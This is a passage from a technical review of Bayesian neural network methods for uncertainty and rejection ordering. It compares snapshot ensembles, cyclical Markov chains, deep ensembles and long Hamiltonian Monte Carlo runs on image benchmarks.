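Averaging over the exact posterior would give the best possible order for rejection if the network's design and prior were right, and a better approximation should then bring the order closer to it. Typical networks meet neither condition. Developers choose the prior for convenience, often as a by-product of weight decay, and the practical versions of variational inference and Laplace depart from the Bayesian method by scaling the penalty or the noise.

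The ensemble-equivalent scores give mixed support to the idea that methods do better when they target the true posterior more directly. The cyclical Markov chain, which targets it most directly, did best of the four Bayesian alternatives to dropout. But snapshot ensembles often did better, although they only save weights from similar training cycles, without adding noise or claiming to sample the posterior. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots were equivalent to an ensemble of 33.8 networks, and 100 samples from the chain to one of 10.5. On ResNet-110 and CIFAR-100, the chain did better, with a score of 12.2 against 6.2 for snapshots. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the usual advantage of snapshots to longer training, since each cycle yields one snapshot but three samples from the chain. Finding several good solutions seems to have mattered more than sampling them in proportion to their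 posterior probability.

Deep ensembles may themselves be closer to a Bayesian answer than their construction suggests. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed that with a large number $n$ of training examples, the exact mutual information for an input is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the posterior variance of its estimate. This has the same form as Toure and Stephens's approximation, and it makes explicit that mutual information should halve when the training data double. A fixed dropout rate does not guarantee this, as Osband objected.

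Jain and Bates also proved that retraining on randomly reweighted copies of the training data gives the correct mutual information as $n$ grows. They split this estimate into a part from reweighting the data and a part from the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. In their neural network experiments, most of the total came from the randomness of training, which a deep ensemble captures. The proof requires that some setting of the weights gives the true class probabilities and that the data could in principle identify it, which is doubtful for a network with millions of interchangeable weights.

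In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues produced the most accurate samples of a network's posterior by running very long chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This type of Markov chain sampling uses the whole training set at every step and takes far more computation than is practical. On ordinary test images, the averaged predictions were more accurate than those of standard training and of deep ensembles. But the closer approximation to the posterior hurt under distribution shift, where a system most needs to abstain. Its predictions on corrupted images were surprisingly poor, and worse than those of standard training.

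Izmailov and colleagues also found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of the long chains more closely than standard variational inference did. Their study focused on accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, so it does not show whether the long chains would have ranked errors better. Comparing the AURC of the same samples with that of softmax response from one ordinary network would test this directly.
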